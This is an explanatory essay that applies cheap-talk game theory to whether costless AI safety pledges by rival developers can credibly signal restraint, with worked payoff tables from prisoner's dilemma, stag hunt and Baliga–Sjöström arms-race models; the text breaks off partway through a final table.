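# When costless AI safety pledges can carry information between rivals

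## How can a pledge that costs nothing tell a rival anything?

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies (Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise the calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy. Such a statement costs nothing to make, so what, if anything, should a rival learn from it?

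Game theorists call such a pledge cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still change what the listener believes. A costly signal, by contrast, is informative because of the burden of sending it. In the textbook case, a degree is evidence of a worker's ability because a less able worker would find it too burdensome to earn. The Georgetown University think tank CSET lists investments in testing facilities among its examples of costly signals in AI. It also counts a public commitment as a costly signal if backing down would hurt the speaker politically, reputationally or financially, so a pledge is cheap talk only to the extent that breaking it has no such consequences. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on states racing to build superintelligence, treat a public statement as a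 weak commitment device and doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival.

In this theory, a player's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as how much a company fears catastrophe or expects to gain by racing. A rival cannot see the type, so it relies on a belief, which assigns a probability to each type the player might be. A best response is the action with the best expected outcome for a player, given its beliefs and what it expects the others to do. Players are in equilibrium when each is playing a best response and their beliefs match how the others actually behave, so no player gains by changing its action alone. Games with talk usually have several equilibria, so showing that one exists does not predict that players will reach it.

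### Sally and the two jobs

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the central idea with a job applicant, Sally, whom the Rayco Corporation wants to hire for one of two positions. One requires high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco initially thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. Each cell lists Sally's payoff first, then Rayco's.

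| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Rayco believes whatever Sally says about her ability. Telling the truth gives her a payoff of 2 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, while lying gives her 0 either way. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco is right to believe her, even without a diploma. This is an informative equilibrium, meaning that different types send different messages and hearing one changes the listener's belief. Without talk, Rayco would give every applicant the undemanding job, because its average payoff would be 1.5 from that job and 0.5 from the demanding one. Talk raises Rayco's average payoff from 1.5 to 2 and Sally's from 0.5 to 1.5.

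Now suppose one number is different. The demanding job pays more and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco still took her word, a low-ability Sally would claim high ability and earn 2 instead of 1. Both types would then say the same thing, so Rayco's belief would stay at 50-50. Rayco would offer the undemanding job, because the demanding one is its better offer only if it thinks high ability is more than 75% likely. This hurts the high-ability Sally most. She ends up with 0 even though she told the truth and Rayco, too, would have done better by believing her. An AI company that sincerely wants to slow down is in her position whenever an insincere one would issue the same press release.

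Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but the listener acts on it, and that action can have a large effect. Farrell and Rabin think a verbal confusion lies behind the common objection that nobody has an incentive to tell the truth when talk is free. Deceiving Rayco into a mistake hurts Sally in the first table but benefits her in the second. Rayco should therefore ask why Sally would want her claim believed, and to answer that, Rayco has to consider whether each type she could be would also want it believed.

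In an intermediate case, Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability, but only somewhat. She can't credibly state an exact level, but a vague claim can still be informative, because the next higher claim would get her a job she couldn't handle. The economists Crawford and Sobel modeled this case in 1982 and found that talk gets vaguer as the speaker's wish to exaggerate grows.

All of this assumes that Sally lies whenever it benefits her. Farrell and Rabin grant that real people lie less than that, but the assumption still seems the sensible place to start for companies with fortunes at stake.

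### Why anyone listens at all

Even the first job example has a second equilibrium, in which Sally's words carry no information. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well say things unrelated to her ability, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Every cheap-talk game has this kind of equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, so equilibrium reasoning alone can never prove that a pledge must carry information. It also can't settle what the words mean, because Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and this would work just as well if Rayco knew the code.

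Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in a case like the first table, and they have a point. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask whether to believe it. For "my ability is high" to convey nothing, Rayco would have to misunderstand plain English from someone with no motive to deceive. The rich-language assumption is that players share a language in which they can express any message and be understood, so talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe it, but not because the listener doesn't understand it.

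Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turned this into a formal test. In the test, a speaker departs from an equilibrium with an unexpected sentence whose literal meaning is "I am one of these types." The sentence is credible if exactly those types would gain from having it believed. An equilibrium fails the test if a credible sentence could upset it. Farrell acknowledged that in some games no equilibrium passes.

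A rich language doesn't always lead to disclosure, either. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one particular task or as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself. She earns 2 in the right task, 1 in the wrong one and 3 as manager; Rayco earns 5, −2 and 3 respectively. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her, but only if Rayco interprets "I won't tell you" as a coded way of naming one of the tasks. If Rayco takes the sentence literally, Sally keeps her secret and gets the manager's job. A company that gains from vagueness whatever its plans are can do the same, and a rival learns nothing about those plans from its silence.

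Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested this reasoning in the laboratory. A sender knew which of two equally likely types it was and sent a message, and a receiver then chose among three actions. Full disclosure always earned the sender 20. In one game, both types would have earned 30 by keeping the receiver uninformed, so a message that revealed nothing was credible. In the other, one type would have earned 50 that way and the other only 10, so only the first had a reason to hide its type, and hiding it would have revealed it. Disclosure was more common in the game where it should survive under Farrell's test, and receivers seemed to understand why senders departed from it. When Lai and Lim replaced the sentences with meaningless symbols, most groups still worked out a code for the first two symbols, but behavior varied much more from group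 to group, so ordinary words evidently help people coordinate on what a message means.

### Two games between rivals

Rayco only has to choose a job for Sally, but AI developers both talk and act, and each one's best action may depend on the other's. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That description fits two quite different games.

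In both games, two developers choose whether to hold back, developing AI slowly with safety work, or to race, pushing ahead at full speed. The payoffs come from Farrell and Rabin, whose players instead choose how hard to work and what to hunt. A's payoff comes first.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

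If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 6, when they could each have had 7 by both holding back. A pledge doesn't help here, because A would still race even if it completely believed B's pledge to hold back.

In the stag hunt, the temptation to race against a restrained rival is gone:

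| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does (9 against 8) and to race if B races (7 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A believes B will hold back with probability p, it expects to earn 9p by holding back and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, by racing. Holding back is better only if p is above 7/8, so A races even if it is 80% sure that B will hold back.

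A pledge matters in this game if it raises p above the threshold. It is less clear whether a costless pledge can do this, because even a developer that intends to race earns more (8 instead of 7) if its rival trusts it and holds back.

Researchers disagree about which payoff table describes AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a lead in AI may not bring the decisive strategic advantage that advocates expect. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on those numbers this is true only because of a tie. Racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back, and better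 against one that races. They also argue that cooperation has further benefits, which could break the tie. Katzke and Futerman go further and describe AI as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Of the two strategies it compares, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, both are possible. The firms in the model exchange no messages, but talk would probably matter most in this middle range, because the firms have two outcomes to choose between.

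A developer can't observe its rival's payoffs. The rival may be a committed racer, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, or a coordination type, with those of the stag hunt. If the rival's saying it was afraid revealed any private information, it would be which of these types the rival is.

### What a pledge is about

Public statements about AI safety usually combine several claims. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the September endorsements, Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's preferences, saying it has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit (Amodei, 2026). He also commits Anthropic to an action, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees without waiting for other companies to agree. Finally, he warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of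 taking over the entire internet.

A claim about preferences resembles Sally's claim about her ability. In both cases, the fact is already settled when the speaker makes the claim, and the listener has to work out who else would say the same.

A speaker can still change its plans, and being believed can change what it wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore have the listener also ask whether the speaker would want to keep its pledge if the pledge were believed. It would in the stag hunt, which makes the pledge self-committing, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Some promised actions also leave traces, which give a rival evidence beyond the pledge once the action begins. The evaluators in Amodei's plan, for example, would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

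The danger is a fact about the world, and it threatens both the speaker and the listener. A rival that accepts the warning may decide that racing is worse for itself than it had thought, even if it doesn't trust the speaker's motives. It can also check the warning using its own models and researchers, but it can't check another company's intentions that way. Still, a committed racer would gain by frightening its competitor into holding back (8 instead of 6 in the first table), so here too the listener has to ask why the speaker wants to be believed.

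A rival can accept one of these claims and reject another. OpenAI could agree with everything said about the swarm and still doubt that Anthropic will slow down. Given the payoffs of the stag hunt, enough doubt would lead OpenAI to race.

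## Does shared fear of catastrophe make a pledge to hold back believable?

A developer that fears catastrophe enough may prefer holding back with its rival over racing ahead alone. Its payoffs are then those of a stag hunt, and it would want to keep a pledge that its rival believed. The example below, which uses invented numbers and is not taken from a published model, shows how much fear this takes. It also shows that the same fear gives a developer that plans to race a stronger motive to make the pledge.

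### How fear changes the payoffs

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. If both hold back or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8. Racing also risks a catastrophe that destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a loss of D. D is how bad a developer thinks the catastrophe would be, measured on the same scale as the prize. The probability of catastrophe is 0 if both hold back, 0.2 if one races and 0.3 if both race.

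If A races alone, the world escapes catastrophe with probability 0.8, and A then wins with probability 0.8. A's expected prize is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and its expected loss from catastrophe is 0.2D. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 16 − 0.2D, 64 − 0.2D |
| **A races** | 64 − 0.2D, 16 − 0.2D | 35 − 0.3D, 35 − 0.3D |

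If B holds back, racing is better for A when 64 − 0.2D > 50, that is, when D is below 70. If B races, racing is better for A when 35 − 0.3D > 16 − 0.2D, that is, when D is below 190. So the developers face a prisoner's dilemma if D is below 70 and a stag hunt if it is between 70 and 190. Above 190, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so a developer needs no reassurance to do it.

When D is 100, the payoffs are:

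| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −4, 44 |
| **A races** | 44, −4 | 5, 5 |

Holding back gives A 6 more than racing if B also holds back, but 9 less if B races. A therefore does better on average by holding back only if B is more than 60% likely, in A's view, to do the same. In the stag hunt range, this threshold is (190 − D)/(50 + D), which falls from 100% when D is 70 to 20% when D is 150. Developers who fear catastrophe more therefore need less assurance that their rival will hold back.

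Fear doesn't stop the race by itself, though. When D is 150, each developer gets −10 if both race and 50 if both hold back. But a developer that holds back alone gets −14, so each keeps racing as long as it expects the other to.

### Two tests of a pledge

Farrell and Rabin explain their two credibility tests with a dinner plan. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her statement is self-committing, since she will want to go there if he believes her. It is also self-signaling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if it is true, because if she were going somewhere else, they would eat apart. Farrell and Rabin consider a statement that passes both tests highly credible.

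A pledge to hold back is self-committing if D is above 70. When D is 100, for example, a developer whose rival believes the pledge earns 50 by keeping it and 44 by breaking it. If D is below 70, the developer does better by breaking the pledge, so fear of catastrophe helps make a pledge self-committing.

The pledge fails the self-signaling test at every level of fear. Suppose A has decided to race. If B believes A's pledge and holds back, A gets 64 − 0.2D; if B races, A gets 35 − 0.3D. A therefore gains 29 + 0.1D from being believed, even though it is about to break its pledge. A developer with no fear of catastrophe gains 29, because it is more likely to win and the prize is more likely to survive. Fear increases the gain, because B's restraint also cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2.

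| D | Game | Trust needed before holding back pays | Racer's gain from being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never pays | 29 |
| 80 | Stag hunt | 85% | 37 |
| 100 | Stag hunt | 60% | 39 |
| 150 | Stag hunt | 20% | 44 |

### Aumann's objection

A frightened developer may pledge to hold back while planning to race because it doesn't expect its rival to believe the pledge. This can happen even when D is 100 and the developer would rather keep a believed pledge than break it. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave this explanation in 1990.

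Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will believe its pledge and hold back, and that B will otherwise race. A then expects 23 from holding back and 24.5 from racing, so it races. It still makes the pledge, because if it said nothing and B raced for certain, it would get only 5. A more trusting A would make the same pledge and keep it. So even if both developers are honest about their fear, B can't tell from the pledge whether A will hold back.

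Aumann concluded that talk does nothing in such a game. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talk will help the players considerably in reaching the better outcome. They offer no proof, and their best evidence is a comparison with price-fixing, in which one of two competing producers tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The offer isn't self-signaling, because a producer that intends to cheat also wants its competitor to cut output. Antitrust law nonetheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. They say the offer would become self-signaling if retaliation left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

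*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) gives Aumann's side formal support. Lo assumes that a listener may take a promise literally or ignore it, but never takes it to mean its opposite. In the game, two players each decide whether to invest. Each gets 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does. If only one invests, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. Whatever a speaker plans to do, it does better if the listener invests, so it can only gain by promising to invest. Every speaker therefore makes the promise, and the listener, still as uncertain as before, invests only if it is optimistic that the speaker will too.

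The result is different when two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Someone who plans to go to the club doesn't want the other person to expect them at the opera. Lo shows that the same assumption about language then leads both people to the place the speaker prefers.

Lo's result means that a pledge can't guarantee restraint in a stag hunt. But mutual restraint is still possible after the pledge, so the result doesn't refute Farrell and Rabin's milder claim that talk helps. The disagreement is about how listeners respond to a promise that might be sincere, which is partly a question for experiments. An early experiment by the economist Gary Charness seemed to favor Farrell.

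### When the speaker might be a committed racer

We have assumed so far that each developer knows the other fears catastrophe and is unsure only about what it will do. Real rivals also doubt each other's fear, so failing the self-signaling test does more damage to a pledge's credibility.

*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) shows this with two firms that each decide whether to invest. Investing earns a firm 100, but only if the other firm invests too. Each firm's investment also has a spillover on the other, positive or negative, whether or not the other invests. Both firms know that investing costs the listener 90. It costs the speaker 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the speaker knows which. At 110, the speaker never wants to invest, so it plays the same part as a committed racer.

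Without talk, nobody invests. Even if a low-cost speaker were sure to invest, a listener who invested would gain 10 with probability 4/5 and lose 90 with probability 1/5, for an average loss of 10. The low-cost speaker stays out too because it expects the listener to stay out.

Now let the speaker announce its cost, and suppose the listener believes it, investing if the speaker claims a low cost and staying out if it claims a high one. The speaker then earns:

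| Speaker's true cost | Spillover | Claims low cost | Claims high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 110 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 90 | +1 | 11 | 0 |
| 110 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

With a spillover of −1, both types tell the truth, because a high-cost speaker that lied would lose 1 when the other firm invested in response. With a spillover of +1, that speaker would gain 1 by lying, so the listener can no longer trust a claim of low cost, and again nobody invests. Joint investment would now earn each firm 11 instead of 9, but the firms can no longer reach it by talking.

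Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this result. If the listener has only two actions, and every type of speaker prefers that the listener take the same one whatever the speaker itself does, then no equilibrium involves any communication. Suppose one message made the listener more likely to take the preferred action than another did. Any speaker sending the less effective message could then do better by switching to the more effective one and leaving its own action unchanged, so no speaker would send the less effective message. Every equilibrium with talk therefore has the same outcome as some equilibrium without it.

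The AI example meets these conditions. A rival's restraint has a positive spillover, meaning that a developer benefits from it whether it holds back or races itself. Suppose B's D is 100 and B thinks A's D is equally likely to be 0 or 100. An A with no fear always races, so B can't be more than 50% confident that A will hold back. B needs to be 60% confident to hold back itself, so it races, and a frightened A races too. Each gets 5, when each would have got 50 if both had held back. A could say that it is afraid and will hold back. If B believed this, a frightened A would get 50 instead of 5, and a fearless A would get 64 instead of 35. Since either kind of A would gain from being believed, the statement gives B no reason to change its mind.

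If B had started out 70% confident that A was frightened, restraint would have been possible without a pledge. So in this kind of game, a pledge can't give the listener trust they didn't already have.

The theorem has limits. Real developers can slow down by degrees, and Baliga and Morris show that talk can carry some information when the listener has three actions, even if every type of speaker ranks those actions in the same order. In their example, one message leads to the middle action for certain, and another leads to a gamble between the best and the worst. The speaker's choice of message reveals something about its type because the two types value the gamble differently. But one type must be exactly indifferent between the two messages, and Baliga and Morris call this kind of communication very fragile. Talk can also be informative when both sides have private types and both speak,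 which is closer to the position of AI developers.

Baliga and Morris also find conditions under which a speaker can fully reveal its type. The game must be self-signaling, and the outcome that follows the truth must be the one the speaker would choose if it could commit in advance. If the low-cost speaker's spillover were −11, for example, joint investment would leave it with −1, so it would claim a high cost to keep the other firm from investing. AI developers in a stag hunt don't have this problem, since both like mutual restraint best, but their game isn't self-signaling.

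### When would a racer not care whether its rival slows?

In a footnote, Baliga and Morris credit the economist V. Bhaskar with noticing that only the committed type's spillover matters. If a committed racer would lose from its rival's restraint, it has no reason to imitate a coordination type, so the pledge can be informative however much the coordination type would benefit from its own rival's restraint.

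A racer in the AI example benefits from its rival's restraint because it is more likely to win and catastrophe is less likely. Suppose a second racer adds no danger, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 whether one developer races or both do. A racer still gains 24 from being believed, however much it fears catastrophe, because its odds of winning improve. Now suppose the racer is also so far ahead that it wins with probability 0.8 even if its rival races. It gets 64 − 0.2D whether or not its rival races, so it gains nothing by being believed.

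A leader in that position would lose nothing by admitting that it was racing. If it slightly preferred its rival to keep racing, it would have a reason to admit this. For example, it might want to copy the rival's published methods or point to the rival when asking a government for lighter rules. A pledge of restraint would then distinguish a cautious leader from one committed to racing. Few AI developers seem to feel this secure, and a developer that worries about being overtaken wants its competitors to slow down.

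In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a second racer that is no further ahead adds no danger. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of risk, where the effective rate of disaster is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

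The middle range, in which the firms have two outcomes to choose between, has width (1 − g)β. As β shrinks, a pledge in this model becomes easier to believe, because a leading racer gains less from its rival's restraint and has less reason to mislead it. But the pledge also becomes less useful, because the middle range shrinks too.

### What models of AI races add

Most models of AI races concern what developers do, not what they say, but they help to show when fear would produce a stag hunt. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by a smaller amount, called enmity. Both states therefore know from the start that they fear disaster more than defeat, yet in some conditions they still take the risk.

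In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a disaster risk below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader also waits, and the states use a less powerful but safer version if they draw level. They also find a middle range in which states avoid the riskier versions only if they expect each other to do so. In that range, a pledge could change the outcome if it is believed.

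They conclude that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states become more willing to use it. The same thing can happen in the AI example if D stays at 100 but the probabilities of catastrophe are halved, to 0.1 when one developer races and 0.15 when both do. A lone racer now gets 62, more than the 50 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Developers that had been holding back would start racing, the risk would rise from 0 to 15%, and a pledge to hold back would no longer be self-committing.

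Stafford and colleagues also find that a state lagging behind is most reckless when it hates losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it caught up, it could reach the same performance more safely. This suggests that a pledge from a state close behind its rival deserves more suspicion than the same pledge from a state that is level with its rival.

Firms may even race when they expect it to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms dividing their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the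 University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A company's decision to race is therefore weak evidence that its fear is fake. The model also implies that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A believed pledge is thus valuable to a cautious firm, but presumably also to a reckless one, because slower competitors improve its chances of winning.

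*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision there, but a larger catastrophe expands the region, because firms expect a loss in more races and still have no reason to leave them. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment. This makes sense if only the firm that deploys pays the penalty, since the penalty, unlike the catastrophe, then depends on the firm's own choice.

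Whether fear can end a race by itself depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds. In the AI example it adds 10 percentage points, which is why holding back becomes best for everyone once D passes 190. If it added nothing, a developer facing a racing rival would gain 24 by racing too, however large D was. *Claim*, a short model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general result. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium if two racers together are no more dangerous than one, but it stops being one if each brings a separate risk and that risk is high enough. When the second racer adds no danger, fear still lowers the amount of trust a developer needs, but it can't make trust unnecessary.

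It also matters which developer is afraid. In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), all players are equally active in equilibrium, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible. If AI races work this way, rivals learn little about how the race will go from a sincere statement of fear by the most cautious company. They would need to hear it from the most reckless company, which they have the least reason to believe. Polborn also finds that adding players makes them less reckless, while the later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds the opposite about adding firms, so neither result should settle how many AI companies there ought to be.

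In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, and the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Raising a rival's trust could therefore be very valuable. But each firm's profit falls as its rival's technology improves, so a firm that never intended to stop would also want its rival to trust it.

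How much such a firm gains depends on how long it can hide what it is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model is deployed. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race unnoticed until then, and its rival can't undo the resulting lead. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough, but when the risk is high, it can survive any delay. Unless firms can see each other's internal progress, a promise of restraint is therefore most exposed to cheating in the middle range, where they most need to coordinate.

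### Is the real race a stag hunt?

Much of the public argument for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins its analysis of the United States and China with that model, and finds that repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the competition worse. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may not be good even for a selfish developer.

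*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, expresses the disagreement as a calculation. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one does, that side wins unless it loses control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The post assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good.

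The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe is high enough to make winning alone a bad bet. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1, 10% when k is 9, and 1% when k is 99. The post argues that extinction is easily bad enough that even a modest probability of it makes an agreement feasible.

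The post partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks that the logic of nuclear deterrence works for AI only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act. If one side builds it in secret and keeps control of it, the other has lost and can't retaliate. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the related argument that an agreement would be unstable in a tight race because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

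The post correctly points out that making defeat worse doesn't move the crossover, because the crossover depends only on what a side would gain by building while its rival holds back. But Ash's worry affects how much trust each side needs. With k at 9 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, holding back is as good as building only if a side is certain that its rival will hold back too. At 20%, it needs to be about 44% confident, or about 62% if losing were three times as bad as winning is good. So a race can be a stag hunt and still be very hard to stop. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

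People also disagree about how bad catastrophe is compared with winning. A commenter under the post notes that someone who expects superintelligence to end aging may think a fast race determines whether they die or live more or less forever. For that person, k might be quite small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to put little weight on the numbers in their payoff tables beyond the ordering. That is reasonable for identifying the type of game, but how much trust a developer needs also depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

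Two developers can therefore face the same dangers and be playing different games, because each acts on its own estimate of how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be. B most needs to know which game A thinks it is in. The post argues that the leaders of the race do take the danger seriously enough, citing their public statements, including estimates of at least 10% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. These estimates may well be sincere, but they are also cheap talk, and a committed racer that privately put the risk near zero would have reason to give the same ones.

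## How can a pledge inform when every rival wants to be believed?

When every type of developer would profess the same fear, a rival learns nothing from hearing it. Baliga and Morris proved this for a single speaker facing a listener with two options. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that two-way talk can avoid this problem. In their game, both sides have private types, speak and act, and one exchange of costless messages can cut the probability of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero. Every type still wants its rival to hold back, but the messages carry information because some types decline to send the reassuring one.

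### How a few committed racers set everyone racing

Baliga and Sjöström's players are governments deciding whether to build new weapons. With AI developers in their place, A's payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −d |
| **A races** | μ − c | −c |

Racing has a net downside c for A, which only A knows. It could include money spent, guilt or fear of what A might cause, minus any private benefit such as prestige. The gain from racing against a rival that holds back is μ, and the loss from holding back while the rival races is d. Both developers know μ and d, and each developer's c is an independent draw from the same range. A developer is a committed racer if its c is below μ and a coordination type if its c is between μ and d.

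Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, d is 1.5 and μ is 0.001. Then only one developer in a thousand is a committed racer. The other 999 would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

A and B race anyway. If A thinks B will race with probability p, A does better by racing whenever A's cost of racing is below μ + p(d − μ). B is a committed racer with probability 0.001, so p is at least 0.001, and A races if its cost is below 0.0025. B reasons the same way, so p must be at least 0.0025, which raises the threshold to 0.0047, and so on.

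| Step in the reasoning | Share of types that race |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 14 | 87% |
| 15 | 100% |

The developers reason through these steps before anyone acts. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) trace the idea to Hobbes, who argued that a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to be aggressive in self-defense.

Fear spreads to every type if, for each possible cost c, the share of types with costs below c is at least c/d. The spread can stop early if low-cost types are rare enough. For example, if costs ran from 0 to 2 instead, a quarter of developers would hold back whatever their rival did, and only 0.2% would race. A single developer could also stop the spread if everyone knew its cost and that cost wasn't very low, so fear reaches every type only when the distrust is mutual.

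### Three types and two messages

Suppose both developers say either "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same moment, before they choose what to do. Tough types would rather say Dove, because a developer that heard Hawk would be inclined to race in self-defense. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if gentle types say Dove and tough types say Hawk, both developers always race.

Their solution groups the toughest types with the gentlest. Very tough developers, who have the lowest costs of racing, say Dove and then race. Fairly tough developers, whose costs are somewhat higher, say Hawk. Peaceable developers, who have the highest costs, say Dove and mean it. The outcome depends on both messages:

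| | B says Dove | B says Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A says Dove** | Peaceable developers hold back; very tough ones race | Both race |
| **A says Hawk** | Both race | Both hold back |

If both developers say Hawk, they can hold back, because each has revealed that it isn't a committed racer. If one says Dove and the other says Hawk, each expects the other to race, so racing is its best response.

The types choose different messages because they have different aims. A very tough developer will race against nearly anyone, so it mainly wants its rival to hold back, and Dove gives it the best chance of that. A fairly tough developer cares most about matching what its rival does. Saying Hawk makes the rival more likely to race but removes all doubt about what the rival will do. A peaceable developer dislikes racing so much that it would rather accept a small risk of being the only one to hold back.

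Let x be the cost cutoff between the very tough and fairly tough types, and y the cutoff between the fairly tough and peaceable types. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the very tough type has share x, the fairly tough type y − x, and the peaceable type 1 − y.

A developer with cost x must be indifferent between saying Hawk and saying Dove insincerely. Hawk saves it the cost of racing if its rival also says Hawk. Dove earns it μ if its rival is peaceable. The two gains must be equal:

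(y − x)x = (1 − y)μ

A developer with cost y must be indifferent between saying Hawk and saying Dove sincerely. If it says Hawk, it pays y unless its rival also says Hawk. If it says Dove, it pays y only when its rival says Hawk, but it loses d when its rival is very tough. This gives:

(1 − 2(y − x))y = xd

When d is 1.5 and μ is 0.001, the solution is x = 0.0404 and y = 0.0636. About 4.0% of developers are therefore very tough, 2.3% are fairly tough and 93.6% are peaceable.

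The table below gives the expected payoffs of one developer of each type, in thousandths. In the last column, the developer holds back if it hears Dove and races if it hears Hawk.

| Type and cost of racing | Dove, then race | Hawk | Dove, then hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, 0.02 | **−19.1** | −19.5 | −61.1 |
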